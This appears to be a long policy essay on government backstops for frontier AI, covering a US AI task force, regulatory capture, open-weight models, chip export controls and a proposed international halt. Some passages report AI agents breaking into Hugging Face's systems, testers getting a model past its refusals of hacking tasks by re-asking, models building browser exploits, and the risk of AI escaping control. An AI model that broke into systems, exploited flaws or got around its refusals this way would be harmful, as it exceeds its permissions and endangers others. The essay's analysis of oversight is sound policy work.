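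A new task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the government's side. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it alongside the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) adds that the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

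The task force warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One task force member is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If companies use it, the system could partly make up for the lack of a federal reporting law.

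The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports that the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

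These dates let outsiders see whether a company has kept its promises, but they don't give anyone a way to respond if it hasn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that voluntary commitments can take the place of enforceable law indefinitely. Baird wants Congress to immediately require reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review, and to give a bipartisan commission six months to propose the rest.

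### How capture happens

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or whoever holds political power, instead of the public. Even without bribery, a regulator can gradually adopt a company's view because it needs the company's money, information or goodwill.

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of how funding can bias an evaluator. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for the ratings, but from the 1970s bond issuers increasingly did. An issuer could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so a strict agency risked losing business. From 2000 to 2007 Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of those given that rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

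The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes this as the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. Who chooses the examiner matters more than who pays, so the analogy fits the White House accord better than FINRA. Under the accord, a company that dislikes its auditor can hire another one the next year, whereas a brokerage firm can't take its fees from FINRA to a more lenient regulator.

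Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If reporting a serious fault makes the auditor 40 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, an honest report costs it $2 million on average. If a softened report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, the penalty has to be above $40 million for honesty to be more profitable. A regulator that rechecked enough reports to raise that chance to 50 percent could deter this with a penalty just above $4 million. If the regulator assigned the auditor and the developer couldn't drop it, most of the temptation to soften reports would disappear.

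Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this kind of remedy on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally hired their own auditors, many of whom reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than finding out whether a model is hiding something. Still, Congress or a state could copy the method for AI audits without waiting for better tests.

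A body that companies can't leave may be captured through its board. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members' interests can change over time and lead the board to neglect the public's priorities, even though the number of seats stays the same. An AI standards board would be especially exposed because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies, hold their shares or rely on them for research funding. A rule that counts only current employees as industry members would miss most of these ties. Members would need to disclose their interests every year and give up shares in the companies they oversee.

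The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that the regulator use only neutral funds to decide what "safe" means, and spend industry money on testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This is more practical than refusing all industry money, because testing needs a lot of compute. It would also correct a weakness in Hassabis's plan, which has the companies help write the first tests.

Public funding removes one source of pressure on a regulator, but political pressure remains. The task force answers to the president, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. The donation would make a decision to spare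 OpenAI hard to trust, though it doesn't prove that anyone bought a lenient policy. The Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic shows the opposite danger, that officials may use their power to punish a company they are in conflict with.

Fixed terms can protect an agency's leaders only if the president respects those terms. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove them only for misconduct or neglect. A regulator with several sources of money and authority would be harder for any one politician to control. For example, Congress could set the regulator's budget for several years at a time, companies could pay it a compulsory fee, and a court could review its orders to halt work.

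### The case for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue for competition between regulators. Under their plan, a government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

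Private regulators could pay market salaries, build their own testing tools and change their methods without waiting for a new law. They could also work in several countries, which would spare developers from meeting many different sets of rules.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers that meet their standards. Participation would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks private experts could set suitable standards faster than legislators, and more predictably than courts that decide cases one at a time after harm has occurred. Developers facing large lawsuits would have good reason to join, but those that expected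 few lawsuits, or were racing to release a model, could stay out.

Both plans still require the government to supervise the private regulators. Officials can't tell whether a regulator has become too lenient unless they can repeat some of its tests and understand the results. The government therefore needs some of the same experts whose scarcity made private regulation attractive, though fewer of them, because checking one assessment in ten takes much less work than carrying out all ten.

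Competition also works best when poor performance soon becomes visible. A government can measure air quality every month, but when the risk is a small chance of catastrophe, a careless verifier may have a perfect record for years and win customers because it charges less. The rating agencies' poor work was similarly hard to see until house prices fell. Hadfield and Clark's system would therefore suit routine security checks better than judgements about whether a model might escape human control.

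Graham Steele draws a similar lesson from banking in the Roosevelt Institute's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026). He thinks self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. In a backstop, private verifiers could do much of the testing and give officials more evidence than a small agency could gather alone. A public body should still decide whether to halt a developer, because a verifier that refuses a certificate can't stop the developer from carrying on without one.

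### Staff, budgets and pay

Governments have given this work very different amounts of money and staff. AISI has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 budget year. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of frontier models, because the office handles the whole AI Act and Europe's policy for promoting AI.

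Companies pay far more than any of the three. AISI has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The ordinary US federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000, and the AI Office has hired technology specialists on fixed-term contracts at roughly €50,000 to €100,000. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. That is roughly eight times the top of AISI's advertised range.

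Some experts accept the lower pay because they want the work. AISI recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its evaluators can examine models from several companies and use classified information that no company has. But evaluators can leave for a much larger salary, and one who hopes to work at a company may hesitate to offend it. Higher pay would therefore help prevent capture as well as fill vacancies. Making evaluators wait before joining a company they had tested would also help prevent capture, though it would put off some applicants unless the government paid them during the wait.

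A government could afford to match the companies' pay. A hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is ten times CAISI's allocation but a tiny part of the federal budget. Civil service pay rules are the larger obstacle. OpenAI's blueprint proposes giving CAISI the flexible hiring powers that Congress gave the office running its semiconductor subsidies, and letting experts from outside government serve for limited periods. They would bring current knowledge, but the agency would have to keep them away from decisions about their former or future employers.

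Staff take longer to acquire than anything else a regulator needs. A government can rent compute within weeks and, in an emergency, issue an order in a day. A new evaluator has to leave another job, obtain a security clearance and learn how to test models that keep changing. Evaluators learn much of this from experienced colleagues, so a small agency can take on only a few newcomers at once.

If each experienced evaluator can train one newcomer a year and a fifth of the staff leave each year, the team can grow by 80 percent a year. At that rate, an agency that starts with ten evaluators would need almost four years to reach 100, while one that starts with 50 would need about 14 months. Doubling the budget during a crisis would not shorten either period much, because growth is limited by the number of people who can train newcomers.

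AI could make a small staff more productive, and OpenAI's blueprint suggests using it in assessments. The regulator would then depend on the companies' own models to judge whether those models were safe, unless it could check the results another way. Borrowing staff from the companies would be the quickest way to expand in an emergency, but the people who knew the dangerous model best would usually come from the company that built it.

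## Models and developers outside the regulator's reach

A regulator can halt only the developers within its jurisdiction, even if it has good evidence, a sensible trigger and clear legal powers. A national halt can fail because developers abroad carry on, or because people keep using open-weight models, whose parameters are available for anyone to download and cannot be recalled. It can also fail because, as training becomes cheaper, new developers can build models that only the largest companies could once afford.

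### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the gap between them and the best closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) is a rough guide to both of the first two problems. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January.

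The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models from March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores behind this estimate come from only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The low end came from short tasks that test one skill at a time, and the high end from long attacks on simulated networks.

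*How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trail closed ones by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. This may be because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. The three-month figure is therefore probably a minimum for difficult real-world work.

A gap of several months leaves a regulator little time. In the earlier comparison of response times, an unprepared regulator took 89 days to act on a report. If the report arrived on the day a dangerous closed model came out, and an open-weight model caught up in 93 days, the halt would begin four days before anyone could download an equivalent.

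OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to break into AISI's Zero Energy network, in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, one should match Astra between January and April 2027. In July AISI did not know whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking skill that closed models had made in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model has now matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest network.

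### What a government can do about a released model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI explains that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo this training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

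Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attack on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

A government could still order websites to stop hosting a dangerous model and cloud companies to stop running it. That would deter casual users, but anyone with a copy and a few chips could keep using it. The regulator's best opportunity to act is therefore before release. According to the Next Web article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open models yet. Congress could require Amazon to submit its next open-weight model for testing,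 but it has no such power over Moonshot.

A ban on all open-weight models would be hard to justify. Organisations can run them without sending private data to a developer, and safety researchers (including some at AISI) need access to weights. It would be better to require stronger evidence that these models are safe. In the earlier example, officials should halt a model once the probability that it is dangerous passes about 2 percent. If missing a dangerous open-weight model would do four times as much harm because nobody can reverse the release, that threshold falls to about 0.5 percent.

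### Cheaper training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a single invention that reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

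Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At the average rate of improvement, it would take about 1,100 chips in two years, 120 in four years and 14 in six. A regulator that monitored only the largest data centres would miss more and more of this training, even if no company moved abroad. The supply of chips is also growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

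### Using chips to extend a government's reach

Chips give governments some influence over developers they cannot regulate directly. American companies such as Nvidia and Google design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A few governments can therefore restrict everyone else's supply. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the United States received 72 percent of the AI computing capacity that countries have acquired since 2022, and China received about 10 percent.

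Officials can count chips as they leave the factory, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre that serves customers with an existing model may look much like one that trains a new model, and inspectors cannot reliably tell them apart from a distance with current technology. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access.

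The United States had long restricted selling advanced chips to China but not renting out the same chips elsewhere, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud computing as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a guide by the law firm Wiley, BIS had held this position since 2009.

A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provided such services have until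 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because buyers there might pass them on, but the rule exempts many American-owned operations.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that limit. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, they could perform in about five months as many operations as it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could also rent amounts below the limit from several unconnected ones, although it would struggle to use them together for a single training run.

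The rule depends on what a seller knows, and a customer may be able to hide its owners from the seller. It does not address chips that China makes itself, or open-weight models that run on a handful of chips. The rule also formally abolished the export-control category for model weights that the government created in January 2025 and stopped enforcing that May.

American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government made it easier to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously refused licences by default, but under the rule in the Federal Register (2026) they consider each application on its merits if the seller meets certain conditions. Chinese developers could therefore buy some chips even as they lost the ability to rent others.

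BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This matters for a backstop because BIS has to enforce the rule, and its staff know best how buyers evade controls. The rule's purpose also differs from a backstop's, since it reduces China's access to computing power whether or not a particular training run is dangerous, and it gives officials no right to see what anyone is training. In a crisis, the United States could use the rule to slow some foreign developers, but would need an agreement to find out whether they had stopped.

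### MIRI's off switch and draft agreement

Countries could build the "off switch" MIRI proposes before they agree whether to use it. A serious AI accident might then persuade them to begin a short pause, giving them time to arrange a longer one. MIRI also thinks governments might have to act without such a warning.

MIRI considered and rejected three alternatives. A national American project to build superintelligence first would mean racing ahead before anyone knew how to control it, and might provoke a war. If development were left to companies, they could still lose control of their systems. Countries could also threaten to sabotage one another's projects, but they would have to spot a dangerous project in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a wider conflict.

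Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement that shows what a halt would involve. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council and persuade or pressure other countries to join. The limits on training depend on how many computing operations a run uses:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
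- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.

The agreement's upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit, so the agreement would forbid training new models with as much compute as many already in use, though existing models could keep running. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they expect better methods to make models below the limit more capable.

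To verify compliance, governments would first find the chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would check in person that the chips were running existing models or doing permitted training. Tamper-resistant controls built into the chips might later replace some of these inspections, but engineers have not finished developing them.

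The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods would otherwise make the limits on computing useless. In the earlier example, the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls below 16 after six years. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to enforce.

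If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then take stronger measures to disrupt its project. They might have little time, because a country with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, again at 40 percent of top speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because people could still use them for existing AI and governments would be more likely to accept the agreement.

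They set demanding conditions for ending the halt, including years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the safety field's methods would work on superintelligence. They also accept that the agreement would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. They answer the last objection by arguing that superintelligence could concentrate far more power in the hands of whoever controlled it. That is a reason to accept some risk, but it does not make surveillance of researchers safe, particularly since countries with weak courts would also carry it out.

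### A treaty that takes effect only when the danger is close

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require less of governments at the start. Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed it in *Time* in November 2024. The United States, China and other countries would promise to halt unsafe development within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. The signatories' public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. The countries would then have an interest in checking one another and stopping anyone else from building such a system.

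A government that doubts the danger loses little by signing, because the halt happens only if the danger appears. This makes the treaty easier to defend than MIRI's agreement, and closer to the idea of keeping options open. But the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time, despite the weaknesses of their tests, and agree with one another. Chinese officials might not trust an American finding that a Chinese model had to be halted, especially if American companies stood to gain.

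The treaty would need much of MIRI's verification system before the condition for a halt was met. If governments started looking for chips only after the institutes raised the alarm, a country that wanted to cheat would have months to hide them. A practical version would therefore include chip records, inspections and shared tests from the start, and delay only the halt. Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. The two plans could share those first steps, though their supporters disagree about how soon to halt.

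Governments had not gone that far by the end of 2026. The UN Security Council discussed AI in September, but the discussion created no binding obligations. The Council can require every UN member to act unless one of its five permanent members uses its veto. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council could help extend a halt they had agreed on to other countries, but it could not impose one on either of them. The year's most forceful cross-border measures were US export controls, which cut foreigners off from American technology but did not require anyone to stop training models.

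### Would a halt at home hand the lead to rivals?

The most common objection to a national halt is that the country's rivals would overtake it. Scher and colleagues largely agree, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

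One reply is that rivals depend on the leader. They can read its published research, hire its former staff, steal its methods or weights, and train their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. If the leader stops producing better models, its rivals have less to copy and should slow down too.

The evidence for this reply is mixed. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese opinion column by 佘 (2026), describes accusations by Anthropic, OpenAI and American security agencies that Chinese companies rely on distillation. After the American companies strengthened their defences, Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months, which some critics took as proof. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October and nearly closed the gap. Moonshot had already said the gains of its previous model, Kimi K3, came from original design work.

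Moonshot has an interest in saying so, and it could have collected answers from American models before the defences improved. Still, the new model makes it hard to argue that Chinese progress comes entirely from copying. Chinese developers have caught up without taking a clear lead, which could be because they rely on copying but could also be because they have much less computing power.

Suppose the leading developer halts while a rival is three months behind and normally advances just as fast. The rival can keep copying the leader's existing models until it draws level. After that, its progress slows by whatever share came from copying.

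| Share of the rival's progress that comes from copying | Rival's lead after a 3-month halt | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 months | 9 months |
| Half | None | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| All | None | None | None |

If the leader halts for no longer than its lead, the rival can catch up but not overtake it. A longer halt lets the rival overtake, but it also slows progress in the world's most advanced AI. If half the rival's progress comes from copying, a year's halt leaves the leader 4.5 months behind, while the best model anywhere is 7.5 months less advanced than it would have been without the halt. Safety researchers everywhere gain those 7.5 months, provided that the leader lets them keep working.

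The calculation could be too optimistic. The rival might spend more once it saw a chance to win, or hire researchers left idle by the halt. It might also steal an unreleased model well ahead of anything public, so a halt should come with much better protection for model weights. On the other hand, a rival with a seventh of the leader's computing power might advance more slowly on its own than the table assumes.

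A short national halt seems defensible when the danger is serious, and it can give diplomats time to seek a matching halt abroad. A national halt of a year or more is much harder to defend without an international agreement, unless the leading country believes its own next model would be more dangerous than letting a rival take the lead.

### Strengthening defences against models nobody can recall

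In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor relying much less on keeping powerful AI out of people's hands. They argue that attempts to contain it will fail because the knowledge to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that containment could leave society fragile, because a single leak would defeat it. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent and withstand harm whichever model an attacker uses. For example, email filters and browsers can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and software companies can use AI to find flaws in their products before attackers do.

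Resilience is the only one of these approaches that still works once a dangerous model is public. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, so defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses for several months before attackers can download anything as good. But they have to use that time well. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The remedy is for developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which doesn't require an order from an AI regulator.

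Other defenders were already struggling in the autumn of 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge in serious software flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was responding, but expected the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal gang can.

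Scher and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be much easier to make than to defend against. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have better tools for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore most convincing for hacking, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. It is weaker for a new disease, since a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and it offers little protection against an AI system that could outwit the defenders.

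A carefully designed halt can support these defences. The June shutdown took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to protect their systems, while attackers kept every open-weight model they already had. A better order would have let those organisations keep supervised access. The regulator could also publish an estimate of when open-weight models would match each dangerous capability it found, so that hospitals, banks and software companies would know how long they had to prepare. For the skills that GPT-6 Astra showed against Zero Energy, that date could be as early as January 2027.

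## How a regulator changes what laboratories and researchers do

The calculation of a backstop's value used a fixed chance that safety research fails. But companies, researchers and donors will react to a regulator in ways that could change that chance. If they take more risk or do less useful research, the backstop could add to the danger it is meant to guard against.

With the same invented figures, the backstop in the starting case lowers the expected loss from 10 to 6.7, and its cost and misuse add 1.1. It does more harm than good if its side effects raise the chance of failure from 10 percent to above about 13.2 percent. With weak testing, the threshold is only about 10.6 percent, so even a small increase could make the backstop harmful overall.

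### Expecting a rescue

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A company might train a more dangerous model because it expects officials to step in, and voters might stop pressing for safety once they hear that an agency is monitoring the companies.

The closest thing to a test of this comes from climate policy. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, and critics fear that people who learn of this backstop will do less to cut emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, told some participants about the technology and others about a different subject, then had them make choices with money they had earned. The information made no detectable difference to their choices. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports a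 similar result from an experiment on about 340,000 Facebook users, except when the messages used extreme messengers or framings. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* cites some contrary evidence from an experimental game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in which the anticipation of moral hazard undermined efforts to cut emissions.

These experiments are better evidence about the public than about companies, which have lobbyists and a lot of money at stake. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls the crowding-out of emission cuts "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will use geoengineering as another reason to do too little. An AI company could likewise tell legislators that new rules are unnecessary because a regulator already tests its models.

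A developer loses sales and time when officials halt its model, unlike an insured driver, who is compensated after a crash. The prospect of a halt should therefore make a company more careful, or more eager to hide the danger.

Companies may also respond to better safety by going faster, which economists call risk compensation. A review by Hedlund in 2000, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found that this happens in some settings but not others, depending on how visible the safety measure is, how much people think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they have. Frontier developers have a strong motive and a lot of control over their own pace, so some compensation seems likely.

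Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this effect with a model of three companies racing through the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed they face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and no company sped up, the chance would fall to 63 percent. But the companies respond by raising the share of compute they use for capabilities from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan calculated, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the gain, which still left everyone safer.

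A commenter on the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* points out that the effect disappears if nobody was already holding back for safety. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 suggest that companies now sometimes hold back for this reason.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which safety research makes things worse by making a model safe enough for the company to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release brings 1 unit of benefit to both the company and society, while a catastrophe would do 5 units of harm to the company and 100 to society. The company will release the model once the risk is below about 17 percent, but society would want it below 1 percent. Research that cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent then leads to a release that would not otherwise have happened.

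A regulator that only helps companies improve their safeguards could push models into this valley. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that officials can block the release of such models, and measures that let developers correct or reverse mistaken releases.

### Working to the test

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a forum post of short fictional stories. In one, Alice works on a company's safety team and worries that a new model has capabilities nobody has fully explored. A federal agency won't approve the model, but its objection is that the model is slightly worse than an earlier version at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. Alice has spent two months investigating the danger she suspects, and a colleague has spent one, but neither has found anything. Her manager orders her to work only on passing the agency's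 test or lose her job.

Rules that Anthropic set for itself had a similar but milder effect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, thinks some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). To meet its security standard, for example, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

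The old policy also put pressure on the people who judged the models, because declaring that a model had reached the next threshold could have triggered the promised pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for changing the policy. A legal halt would increase the pressure, because a company cannot rewrite a law as it can its own policy. This pressure is a good reason to have someone outside the company measure capabilities.

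Other companies may aim only to avoid attention. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who attack AI systems to find their faults, warns that testers who focus on compliance look only for harms that regulators or managers already recognise. One participant thought regulators were unlikely to single out their company, which would "aim to be the second least" compliant in the industry. One interview can't show how common this attitude is, but a regulator that punishes only the worst offender gives other companies a reason to adopt it.

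Karnofsky explains how Anthropic's policy produced better safeguards. Researchers gave priority to new filters against jailbreaks largely because the policy required them. Departments with other priorities then had to help run the filters cheaply, deal with customers' complaints and judge requests for exemptions. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak target was achievable, but protecting model weights from state hackers, which the later levels seemed to require, was not.

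A backstop has to deal with dangers for which nobody can set an achievable target. A regulator could set achievable targets for everyday safeguards and order a halt only for dangers with no known remedy. If it set impossible targets for every model, laboratory staff would spend their time arguing about whether the targets applied to theirs.

### Costs for small safety groups

In another story in the forum post, an agency that controls access to compute refuses to let a small group run a harmless experiment in interpretability (the study of how models work inside), while it approves huge runs for leading AI companies and defence contractors. Those companies have long-standing relationships with the government, and the application forms suit their work. The post compares this with American environmental law, whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable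 ones.

Current AI laws mostly avoid restricting safety research. California's threshold, for example, is far above the amount of training compute a small research group could afford. Stricter plans could restrict this research. MIRI's draft agreement would require approval for training runs at a ten-thousandth of California's threshold, which could include safety experiments.

Paperwork also costs a small group proportionately more. If an application takes $500,000 worth of lawyers' and engineers' time, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 10 percent of the budget for a research group with $5 million.

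Large companies' safety researchers can suffer too if an order is badly drafted, as Anthropic's foreign staff could have under the June export controls.

### Slowing the most careful companies

A rule can slow careful companies the most if others can ignore it cheaply. Suppose complying with California's law costs $10 million. A company that expects at most one fine, of up to $1 million, saves money by breaking the law, while a competitor that complies pays the full $10 million.

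The scrupulous company may then become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and once both participants in a pair had chosen it, they were more likely to keep choosing it. Participants tended to choose it less often when the maximum risk to themselves was high. They were not company directors, but the result fits Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause. The experiment also suggests that penalties should be large enough to make unsafe development risky for the company itself.

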